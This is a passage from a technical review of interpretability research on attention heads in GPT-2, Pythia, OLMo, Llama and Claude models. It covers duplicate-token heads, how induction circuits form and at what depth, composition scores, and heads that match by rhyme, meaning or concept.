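Balogh concluded that L3H0 attends to all earlier text indiscriminately and removed it from the list, leaving three heads. But the sentence test suggests that L3H0 is selective. In a sentence of about ten words, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each earlier token at least 0.1. L3H0 gave a random earlier token 0.005 and an earlier copy 0.277.

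L3H0 may instead attend to the first token whenever it finds no copy. If the control counts that token as part of the earlier text, it would record a false alarm every time. This would also explain the 100% false-alarm rate of L5H5, one of the comparison heads, because L5H5 is an induction head and induction heads commonly attend to the first token when they find no copy.

Evidence from the weights also suggests that L3H0 detects repeats. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into components that each read one direction and write another. One component in the output of L3H0 responds to repeated names and tokens. It is among the strongest inputs to L8H6, a head that helps steer attention away from the repeated name in the Mary-and-John circuit. L3H0 therefore probably does match tokens, though less cleanly than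 the two heads in layer 0. If so, this kind of matching in GPT-2 small extends to a relative depth of 0.27 rather than 0.09.

L1H11 is also less clear-cut than its place on the final list suggests. With 50 distinct tokens in the text, its false-alarm rate is the same as L3H0's. Balogh kept it because its false alarms increase as a Bloom filter's would. A Bloom filter is a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set and makes more mistakes as it fills up. The fit to the Bloom filter formula is nearly perfect, but the formula has two adjustable parameters and only two of the five measurements are below 100%, so almost any two such values would allow a close fit. The evidence that L1H11 detects repeats is its strong preference for them in the sentence and Wikipedia tests, which does not depend on the comparison with a Bloom filter.

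### How exact is the match?

To find out how similar two tokens must be to match, Balogh chose 100 target words and replaced the second occurrence of each with words at ten levels of similarity to it, measured by the cosine similarity of their GPT-2 embeddings. For the target "chapter", the replacement was "trilogy" at 0.5 and "sulfur" at 0.1. Together with exact repeats, synonyms and unrelated words, this gave 1,284 sentences.

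Attention fell steadily in all the heads as the replacement word became less similar to the original, but the rates differed. At a similarity of 0.9, L0H5 kept only 17% of the attention it gave to an exact repeat, L0H1 kept 44% and L1H11 kept 50%. At 0.5, L0H5's attention was at noise level, while L1H11 still gave 17% of the replacement words enough attention to count as a false alarm. L0H5 therefore comes close to strict token-identity matching. L1H11 also responds to related words, so it is content-addressing in the looser sense.

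The decline is gradual, as expected from a dot product, which changes smoothly as the embeddings move apart. It does not require a separate mechanism for judging similarity of meaning. Balogh did not analyse the query and key weights, but the decomposition by Kamoda and colleagues shows directly that these weights favour identical tokens in L0H1.

### Where these heads sit

Balogh ran the sentence test on three more models and counted the qualifying heads in each third of the stack.

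| Model | Heads in total | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 37 heads, 31 are in the early third and none are in the late third. The row for GPT-2 small leaves out L3H0, which is also in the early third.

Balogh also classified other types of heads in GPT-2 small. The three remaining heads that he calls membership-testing heads are in layers 0 and 1, 11 previous-token heads are in layers 2 to 6, and 16 induction heads are in layers 5 to 11. At the bottom of this model, token matching therefore comes before the previous-token heads, the reverse of what the three-part picture predicts. This order does not hold in every model, since Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B both have previous-token heads in their first layer. The difference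 may come from how the models encode position, but Balogh tested no model from either the Gemma or Llama family.

Head weights give some independent support for early token matching. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* splits each head's combined query and key matrix into a symmetric part, whose score stays the same when two tokens are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign. Matching identical tokens is symmetric, but preferring whichever token came first is not. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, a larger antisymmetric share went with a lower duplicate-token score (correlation −0.59) and a higher previous-token score (0.47). The heads with unusually symmetric matrices were mostly in layer 0.

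A head can be symmetric without matching content, though. In a model with learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which is also a largely symmetric operation. The same study reports that the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small have partly symmetric profiles.

These findings seem to conflict with *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, where early heads were mostly positional. But in that paper's test, a duplicate-token head can respond only if the prompt's last token also appears in the listed sentences.

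The first layer is neither entirely positional nor entirely content-matching. Of the 12 heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, L0H1 and L0H5 detect repeats, and L0H7 joins neighbouring pieces of words. The six heads that Gibson studied, half the layer, fit neither category because they average over the surrounding text.

Balogh, the sole author, tested models of at most 708 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of current ones, and used sentences built from templates in most of the experiments. The number of membership-testing heads rises from 3 in GPT-2 medium to 27 in GPT-2 large, but two or three models of one family are too few to show how the count changes with model size.

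### What the model does with a match

The four original candidates for "membership-testing heads" contribute at least as much to the model's predictions when no word repeats as when one does, although the name suggests they matter mainly for repeats. Balogh ablated the four heads together and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. The main method, mean ablation, replaced each head's output with its average over 50 sentences. Perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Ablating four induction heads in the same way changed perplexity by only 1.5% and −0.1%, respectively.

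The analysis in *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT 2* suggests why mean-ablating a duplicate-token head could harm predictions on any text. When a token is new, the head attends to the token itself. Its output then depends mainly on that token's embedding and works roughly like a second embedding added by the first layer. Mean ablation replaces this output with a vector that is the same for every token.

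But this explanation is incomplete. When Balogh set the heads' outputs to zero, which also removes the extra embedding, perplexity rose by 14.3% on sentences with a repeat but fell by 0.3% on those without. Balogh considers this method less reliable because zeroing other heads in the same layers gave very different results depending on which heads were chosen. Whether the heads appear to serve new tokens as well as repeated ones therefore depends on the ablation method.

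According to the post, L0H5 also passes on the average position of the identical tokens it attends to, along with the token's embedding. For a new token at position 500, this average is 500. If the same token also occurred at position 200, the head divides its attention between the two and the average is 350. Other first-layer heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, which provides an estimate of the current position.

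Some neurons in the feed-forward network of the same layer combine the two and respond to the difference. One of them, neuron 1168, becomes more active the further back the copies are. Its activation increases by about 1.0 when the average distance is 100 tokens. It tends to respond to terms that recur perhaps once a paragraph and not to common words, whose copies are too close together. The head selects tokens by content but gives the neuron information about position. The post does not establish whether later layers use this information.

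### Why exact matching is easiest near the embedding

Suppose a token with embedding $e$ occurs at positions $i$ and $j$. At any layer, one can write the two residual vectors as $x_i = e + c_i$ and $x_j = e + c_j$, where $c$ is everything other than the token's embedding. If $M$ is the head's combined query and key matrix, and if we ignore layer normalisation and rotation, the attention score is

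$$x_i M x_j^\top = e M e^\top + e M c_j^\top + c_i M e^\top + c_i M c_j^\top$$

Only the first term compares the token with itself. In the first layer of GPT-2, $c$ is just a position vector, and in a RoPE model it is zero. A head in that layer can then detect a repeated token with any matrix that makes the first term large for identical tokens and small for different ones. Each later layer adds a context-dependent vector to $c$, and the context differs between the two occurrences. A head in a later layer can still compare token identities, but only if it reads directions of the residual stream in which $e$ is preserved and $c$ is small.

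A standard transformer receives token identity once, at the embedding, and does nothing to renew $e$ in later layers. *TIDE* (2026) treats this as a weakness and proposes an architecture that supplies token identity again at every layer. Some parts of trained models even remove it. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) studied feed-forward neurons that respond to particular tokens and found that over 80% of them write a vector pointing away from the token that activates them. The same vector often points towards likely next tokens, so the removal happens as the network prepares a prediction.

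*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers through most of the first half tend to erase what is already in the residual stream, and layers begin to strengthen it around the middle. The measurement covers the whole residual vector, so it does not show how much of what is erased is token identity.

Token identity can still be recovered in the higher layers, at least in BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in missing words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) trained a mapping at each layer to recover the original token from the residual vector. Accuracy declined with depth, but the mappings still identified most tokens at every layer. A mapping trained on layer 1 did much worse on higher layers, recovering fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, which suggests that the information was still there but in a different form. BERT's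 training may preserve token identity more than next-token prediction does. If next-token models keep it in a similar way, their higher heads can still match identical tokens, but with different query and key weights from those that work on the raw embedding.

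## Why do induction heads need earlier layers, and where do they sit?

An induction head needs at least one layer below it because it matches on information that a previous-token head must write first. In trained models, induction heads sit at relative depths from about 0.1 to 1, so this requirement does not confine them to the middle of the stack.

### The circuit in one-hot vectors

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and the text is A B C A. We divide the residual stream into three blocks of three dimensions each, for the current token, the previous token and the prediction. At the start, only the current-token block is nonzero.

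The previous-token head attends one position back and copies the current-token block there into the previous-token block of its own position. Position 2 then holds B in its current-token block and A in its previous-token block.

In a later layer, the induction head's query reads the current-token block and its key reads the previous-token block. If $e(t)$ is the one-hot vector of token $t$ and the head multiplies the match by 5, the attention score is

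$$s_{ij} = 5\; e(t_i)\cdot e(t_{j-1}) = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } t_{j-1} = t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table shows the scores and weights from position 4, where the current token is A.

| Position | Current-token block | Previous-token block | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

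The OV circuit reads the current-token block of the attended positions and writes it into the prediction block. The result is 0.980 for B, 0.013 for A and 0.007 for C, so the model predicts B.

The previous-token and current-token blocks have to be separate. If the previous-token head wrote into the current-token block, position 2 would hold both A and B, and a query for A would match positions 1, 2 and 4 equally well.

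*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no feed-forward networks, are enough for this task. The first layer needs only position and the second needs only content, so the smallest possible circuit follows the order in the three-part picture. Training can find the same solution. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks the 19 numbers that describe a two-layer model during training. Three become large: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the query to that item, and one outputs the label. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough to match on any number of preceding tokens.

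### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and the positions themselves. In the sequence A B C A, an induction head at the last A should attend to B, because B followed the earlier A. If we change the first token to C, B is no longer the right target, but the score between positions 2 and 4 stays the same because neither of their tokens has changed. A previous-token head in the same layer cannot supply the missing information, because all heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

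This argument rules out a single induction head in the first layer, but many heads together might solve the task in some other way. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is very large. The proof turns the model into a way for Alice to send Bob a single message. Alice holds $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and Bob holds a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Bob must work out the bit $f_{i^*}$ from Alice's message. Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

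The two of them now build a text of $n = 2k+1$ tokens:

$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \dots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. The final "?" then has one earlier occurrence, immediately before $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the induction task outputs $f_{i^*}$, the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer model, the output of a head is a weighted average over all tokens, and Alice can calculate the part that comes from the $f$ tokens without knowing anything about Bob's. For each head, Alice sends the average of those values and the logarithm of their total weight. With $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision, the message has about $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor $c$. It must carry at least $k$ bits, so

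$$c\,h\,m\,p \;\ge\; k = \frac{n-1}{2}$$

The layer's size must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. The argument fails for a two-layer model, because the second-layer key of $f_{i^*}$ can contain the "?" before it, which Alice does not know. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows with the logarithm of $n$.

The theorem barely constrains models of ordinary size. One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, or about 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision. A text of 1,024 tokens requires only about 512 bits, ignoring the constant, so a single layer of that width might be large enough.

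The evidence for real models is experimental. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained on about 10 billion tokens never formed induction heads. The team then changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in using earlier text that otherwise appears only in deeper models. An induction head therefore needs a key that depends on two neighbouring tokens, and a standard transformer needs an earlier layer to produce it.

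### The circuit in a trained model

*What Survives the Reset* analyzes the induction circuit of a 12-layer model with RoPE and 127 million parameters. The model has previous-token heads in layers 1 and 4 (L1H8 and L4H9) and induction heads in layers 4, 5, 7 and 8 (L4H2, L5H8, L7H1 and L8H6). L5H8 gets 53% of its key through L1H8 and 35% through L4H9. Removing both lowered L5H8's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01. L4H2 cannot use L4H9, which is in the same layer, so it has to get information about the previous token from lower layers.

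The four induction heads also match on content in the RoPE sense, with 84% to 88% of their query and key in the 12 slowest of the 32 rotating pairs and only 2% to 3% in the eight fastest.

This circuit has one more step than the derivation. The previous-token heads need a vector that is the same at every position, so that their attention depends only on distance. The feed-forward network of layer 0 supplies that vector. When the team set the network's output to zero, L1H8's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03 and L5H8's from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average kept both heads working. In this model, the circuit therefore starts in layer 0 and continues with a previous-token head in layer 1, so layer 2 is the earliest layer where an induction head can sit. Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B have previous-token heads in their first layer, so they seem not to need the extra step.

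The team also wrote the circuit by hand into a model with random weights, using separate 64-dimensional subspaces as the blocks in the derivation. Before any training, the four induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from purely random weights.

GPT-2 may also perform induction in a second way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions. The induction head then shifts those positions forward by one and attends there. This mechanism uses Q-composition rather than K-composition, but it still requires an earlier layer. It would give the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2's lowest layers a use. Models with RoPE cannot use it in this form because their residual stream contains no position vectors.

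### Where induction heads are found

In a 12-layer model, the circuit allows an induction head anywhere from layer 1 to layer 11, a relative depth of 0.09 to 1. In the depth data that Olsson's team published in 2022, induction heads formed in the last layer of small attention-only models. In five- and six-layer models with feed-forward networks, they were more often in the second-to-last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half.

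In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three open models with 16 layers each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the induction target was at least 50 times its average attention to other positions.

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers with induction heads | Relative depth |
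|---|---|---|---|
| Small attention-only models (Olsson and colleagues) | up to 6 | last | 1 |
| Small models with feed-forward networks (Olsson and colleagues) | 5 and 6 | mostly second-to-last | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Larger models (Olsson and colleagues) | 24 and 40 | mostly first half | mostly below 0.5 |
| Model in *What Survives the Reset* | 12 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.36 to 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B (Xu) | 16 | 4, 7, 7 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
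| OLMo 1B (Xu) | 16 | 2, 4, 12 | 0.13 to 0.80 |
| OLMoE (Xu) | 16 | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 0.33 to 0.80 |

Induction heads sit around the middle of the stack on average, but their depth varies widely. A six-layer attention-only model has its induction heads in layer 5, though it could have them in layer 1. OLMo 1B has one near the bottom and another at a relative depth of 0.80, where, according to the three-part picture, heads prepare the output.

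The shift towards the first half in larger models is hard to interpret because, besides being deeper, Olsson's larger models were wider, had better training data, and included heads that can attend only within a fixed window. The team published the depth data as plots of individual heads, without counts per layer. The location of individual heads is also sometimes uncertain. The paper's table lists one induction head of the 40-layer model in layer 8, but its text puts the same head in layer 26.

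In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reports that induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models mostly start appearing around the middle layers. One example is in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, at a relative depth of 0.45. Other work has found heads with high induction scores beyond the middle of GPT-2 small, all the way up to the last layer.

### Reading the wiring from the weights

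If a previous-token head supplies an induction head's keys, the directions in which it writes should overlap with those from which the later head's keys read. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, measures this. For K-composition, let $W_{OV}$ be the earlier head's combined value and output matrix, and $W'_{QK}$ the later head's combined query and key matrix, both acting on column vectors. The score is

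$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W'_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W'_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high if the directions that the earlier head writes most strongly are also those that the later head reads most strongly.

Yamagiwa and colleagues object that a few strong directions can dominate this score, and use the projection kernel instead. It ignores strength and compares only the two subspaces, $S$ for writing and $S'$ for reading. The first principal angle $\theta_1$ is the smallest angle between any direction in $S$ and any direction in $S'$. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to the number of dimensions $m$. The kernel adds up the squared cosines:

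$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. PK is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and $m$ if they are the same.

A small example uses four perpendicular directions, $b_1$ to $b_4$. The earlier head writes along $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the later head reads from $b_2$ and $b_3$, so they share only $b_2$. The strengths vary across the table.

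| Strength of writing along $b_1$, $b_2$ | Strength of reading from $b_2$, $b_3$ | CS | PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1, 10 | 10, 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

PK stays the same because the overlap hasn't changed. If the later head read from a direction between $b_2$ and $b_4$, at 60 degrees to $b_2$, instead of from $b_2$ itself, PK would fall to 0.25.

For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the formula in Yamagiwa's paper gives an average PK of 5.3 out of 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. In trained models, PK varies more than this even between pairs of weights with no obvious connection, so a value outside that range does not prove that two heads work together.

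In the two-layer model described earlier, PK singled out the links from the two main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these links, and it was also relatively high for several other links. In GPT-2 small, the two measures of K-composition agree well over all pairs of heads (rank correlation 0.84) but not among the pairs that either measure places in its top 3% (−0.11), which are the pairs one would use to draw a wiring diagram.

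Yamagiwa's diagram for GPT-2 small connects the 20 pairs of heads with the highest PK for each type of composition. In the K-composition part, previous-token heads such as L4H11 and L5H6 connect to induction heads. In the Q-composition part, L8H10 connects to L9H6, L10H1 and L10H6. L8H10 is an S-inhibition head, which steers attention away from the repeated name in the Mary-and-John circuit. The table gives examples of each class with their layers.

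| Class | Examples | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H5, L3H0 | 0 to 0.27 |
| Identity | L0H3, L1H11, L4H7 | 0 to 0.36 |
| Previous-token | L4H11, L5H6 | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| Induction | L5H5 | 0.45 |
| S-inhibition | L8H10 | 0.73 |
| Name mover and its backups | L9H6, L10H1, L10H6, L11H3 | 0.82 to 1 |

The classes overlap. For instance, L10H7, at a relative depth of 0.91, lowers the probability of names it attends to but also has a high induction score.

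An identity head attends almost entirely to its own position. Most identity heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layers, but L4H7 is an exception. L4H7 reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that the keys of many later heads read from, so it may relay information from earlier layers to later ones. But the residual stream already carries information to later layers, and Yamagiwa's team did not establish what L4H7 adds.

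Overlap in the weights also misses some connections. Wang and colleagues had traced some connections in the Mary-and-John circuit that have low PK values and are absent from the diagram. Both measures also leave out the feed-forward networks. In the 12-layer model of *What Survives the Reset*, neither would detect that L5H8 receives about half of its query through the feed-forward network of layer 0.

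### Many heads for each step

The derivation has one previous-token head and one induction head, but trained models usually have several of each. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, traced the connections in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The model sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a third image of one of those characters, and has to give the matching label. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot memorise them.

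Three heads in the first layer attend to the previous token. To find out which second-layer heads use them, the team left only one head active in each layer and measured accuracy. First-layer head 1 supported second-layer head 3, head 2 supported heads 1, 2 and 3, and head 5 supported heads 1 and 3. The composition score picked out the strongest of these connections, but the team found it much harder to interpret than the ablations.

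The second-layer heads can also replace one another. Accuracy fell from 99.99% in the full model to about 98% both when head 3 was the only active second-layer head and when it was the only one removed. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. Testing by removing one head at a time would therefore make most of these induction heads appear to do nothing.

The rest of the first layer also matters. Singh's team removed groups of first-layer heads while holding either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors fixed.

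| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with the patterns kept | Accuracy with the values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads determine where the second layer attends, as in the derivation. The other five heads help determine what it copies, through V-composition, which the derivation does not include. The copying step may be simpler in language models, but the result is a reason not to treat an induction circuit as a single pair of heads. In a deeper model, redundant induction heads can be in several layers, and a layer profile of their scores cannot show which of those layers could be removed without hurting the model's performance.

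### When induction heads form, and whether their layer is fixed

Induction heads form early in training, and the time depends on how the model sees its data rather than on its size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training tokens $N$ at which prefix-matching scores start to rise:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

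$B$ is the number of sequences per training step and $C$ the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as for the Pythia models, it gives about 0.8 billion. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B are roughly in line with the formula. For the strongest head, the ratio Xu used to identify induction heads was about 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion.

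Neither the formula nor the model's initial weights predict which heads will become induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* trained the same randomly initialised transformer layers three times, with a different data order, tokeniser and embeddings each time. The three runs produced 12 induction heads in total and had none in common. When the layers had first been trained on other English text, the later runs reused the existing circuit, and three of the four induction heads that appeared were the same in every run. This comparison does not show whether the layer varies, because runs with different induction heads in the same layer would also count as having none in common.

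Even within one training run, the set of induction heads changes. Xu identified the induction heads at up to ten points in each model's training and compared the first set with the last. Of all the heads in either set, only 29% to 33% were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads, L7H15 and L6H1, began with ratios of 165 and 156 and ended at 3 and 1. In Pythia 1B, L7H0 showed no induction at first and ended with a ratio of 113.

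The fading heads that turned into attention sinks stopped mattering for induction. In Pythia 1B, removing the group of fading heads lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points early in training and had no effect at the end. L6H1 in OLMoE instead became a duplicate-token head, and removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing L3H15, which had detected duplicates throughout, lowered it by 3.2 points. These two drops are large because the full model's accuracy on this test was only 4% to 5%.

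Xu concludes that detecting the earlier copy of a token is a step in the induction circuit. That step is part of the route that Olsson's team described for GPT-2, but not of the standard circuit. GPT-2's route also depends on position vectors, which OLMoE lacks. It is therefore unclear how OLMoE's duplicate-token heads contribute to induction.

The turnover may also move induction to higher layers. The late arrivals that Xu describes, in layer 7 of Pythia 1B, layer 9 of OLMoE and layer 12 of OLMo 1B, are all above the strongest early heads of the same model. However, one of the early heads that faded in OLMoE was higher, in layer 10. Xu had only one training run of each model, and the late arrivals could be in other layers in a second run.

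## What do middle-layer heads match when the tokens differ?

Literal induction heads match identical tokens, but the same circuit can match on anything that lower layers write into the residual stream, such as a word's sound, its meaning or its role in a pattern. Several models have heads in their middle layers that match on such computed properties. Literal copying also occurs above those layers, and some heads match on an abstract property but then copy a literal token.

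### From literal to fuzzy induction

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. They computed an induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens and found induction heads at all depths. The early ones mostly copy literally, while those in the middle layers also respond when the tokens differ. They may match "aunt" with "uncle", a word with its translation or antonym, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The induction score counts only literal matches, so the evidence for this trend with depth comes from inspecting individual heads.

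One middle-layer head matches rhymes. In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", which the tokeniser splits into two tokens. "Gleam" has not occurred before, so a literal induction head would find no match. This head attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

To find out why, the team split the attention score into contributions from features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that tends to be active for one recognisable property, and the team used a dictionary of 10 million of them. Let $u_a$ be the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ its activity at position $i$. If we ignore layer normalisation and rotation, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

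$$x_i M x_j^\top \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a M u_b^\top$$

where $M$ is again the head's combined query and key matrix. The largest terms show which property of the current token matches which property of the earlier one. A similar sum for the OV circuit shows what the head copies.

| Part of the head | Literal induction | Rhyme head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the current token is X | an "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
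| Key | the token before this one was X | a line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value | the current token is Y | the current token is a line break |
| Output | predict Y | predict a line break |

Only the QK circuit is fuzzy. After the head finds the line break by sound, it copies that token as a literal induction head would. The head also depends on lower layers to move information about the sound of "dream" to the line break that follows it, where the key is computed.

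### Heads that are harder to describe

Heads that match literal tokens don't always follow a simple rule. One early-layer head in Haiku 3.5 has three unrelated behaviours. It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model track the width of a line. It attends from "776" to "1" in a year such as 1776, which the tokeniser splits into those two pieces. It also joins the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

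The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so they probably do not share one hidden rule. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from its attention patterns or features. Attention between line breaks is token-identity matching, but the head does not match repeated tokens in general, so a duplicate-token score on random tokens would probably miss this behaviour.

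Earlier work named one middle-layer head for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but the head seems to have one broad behaviour. None of the texts that activate it most strongly contain such questions. In the analysed examples, the keys mark some content as relevant, the query indicates that the model is about to produce that kind of content, and the OV circuit copies it. The relevant content may be the correct option in a quiz, the label in a sentiment task or the next speaker in a dialogue.

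Different features are active in each case, and they point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The head's key weights bring them close together, so one query can match any of them. In the early head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature after the same projection are all about years. Luger's team thinks the answer-selection head has a single behaviour but is not certain, partly because the description is too vague to test on every example.

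Another middle-layer head attends to items that do not belong with the current one. The team wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is foreign. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The team measured the cosine similarity between each country's query and the keys of different cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. It was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse an existing relation. The foreign city gets more attention because the head suppresses the country's own cities, which the team calls same-set suppression.

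On ordinary text, this head's attention can look random. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it puts 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head attends from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation, and writes features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head's keys read those features, which is K-composition. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above Zambia but well below Ivory Coast, so the mechanism explains only part of the attention.

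The head is content-addressing even though it does not match on the word "a" itself. Scores that classify heads by comparing tokens would miss this kind of match. The city test does not describe everything the head does, since some of the texts on which the head is most active have no odd one out and others are not about places.

### Copying whole words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

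Their test uses words that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt has a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the first piece, "w". In a second prompt, other random tokens replace everything in the first half, so the model has nothing to copy. The team takes one head's output at the last random token of the first prompt and inserts it at the same place in the second. It then measures how much the probability of "ax" rises one position later:

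$$\text{concept score} = P(\text{ax} \mid \text{head output inserted}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{no insertion})$$

The head's output is inserted two tokens before "ax", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word. For token induction, the team replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. To check that concept heads do not just copy several tokens in a row, the team also measured the effect two tokens ahead on random tokens. The largest effect on random tokens was at most a third as large as on real words.

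Token induction heads and concept induction heads overlap little and attend to different places. When the next word is "windowpane", token induction heads attend to its first piece, "window", and concept induction heads attend to its last piece, "ane". Concept heads are mostly in layers somewhat before the middle. Token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers, the opposite of what one would expect if heads became more abstract with depth. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the strongest concept head is in layer 14, a relative depth of 0.45. In OLMo-2-7B, the four strongest concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and the strongest token heads include heads in layers 9, 18 and 21.

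Ablation shows that concept heads and token heads have different functions. Feucht's team gave the models a numbered list of ten words and the start of a second list containing their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Replacing the outputs of concept heads with their averages reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but hardly affected copying in Llama-2-7B. Ablating token heads destroyed the models' ability to copy nonsense tokens but left translation intact. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a shorter form with the same meaning. The results for Pythia were less clear because ablating its token heads also damaged translation.

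The information that concept heads carry does not depend on the language. Researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt asking Llama-2-7B to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into the model's run on a Japanese-to-Chinese translation prompt. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

These experiments show that concept heads copy meanings, but not that the heads use meaning to find what to copy. In the test that identifies concept heads, the same random tokens precede the word in both halves, so a head can find the word by matching those tokens literally. The translation lists have item numbers, which a head could also match literally. A concept head could therefore match a literal token and copy a meaning, the reverse of what the rhyme head in Haiku 3.5 does.

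### Matching by role

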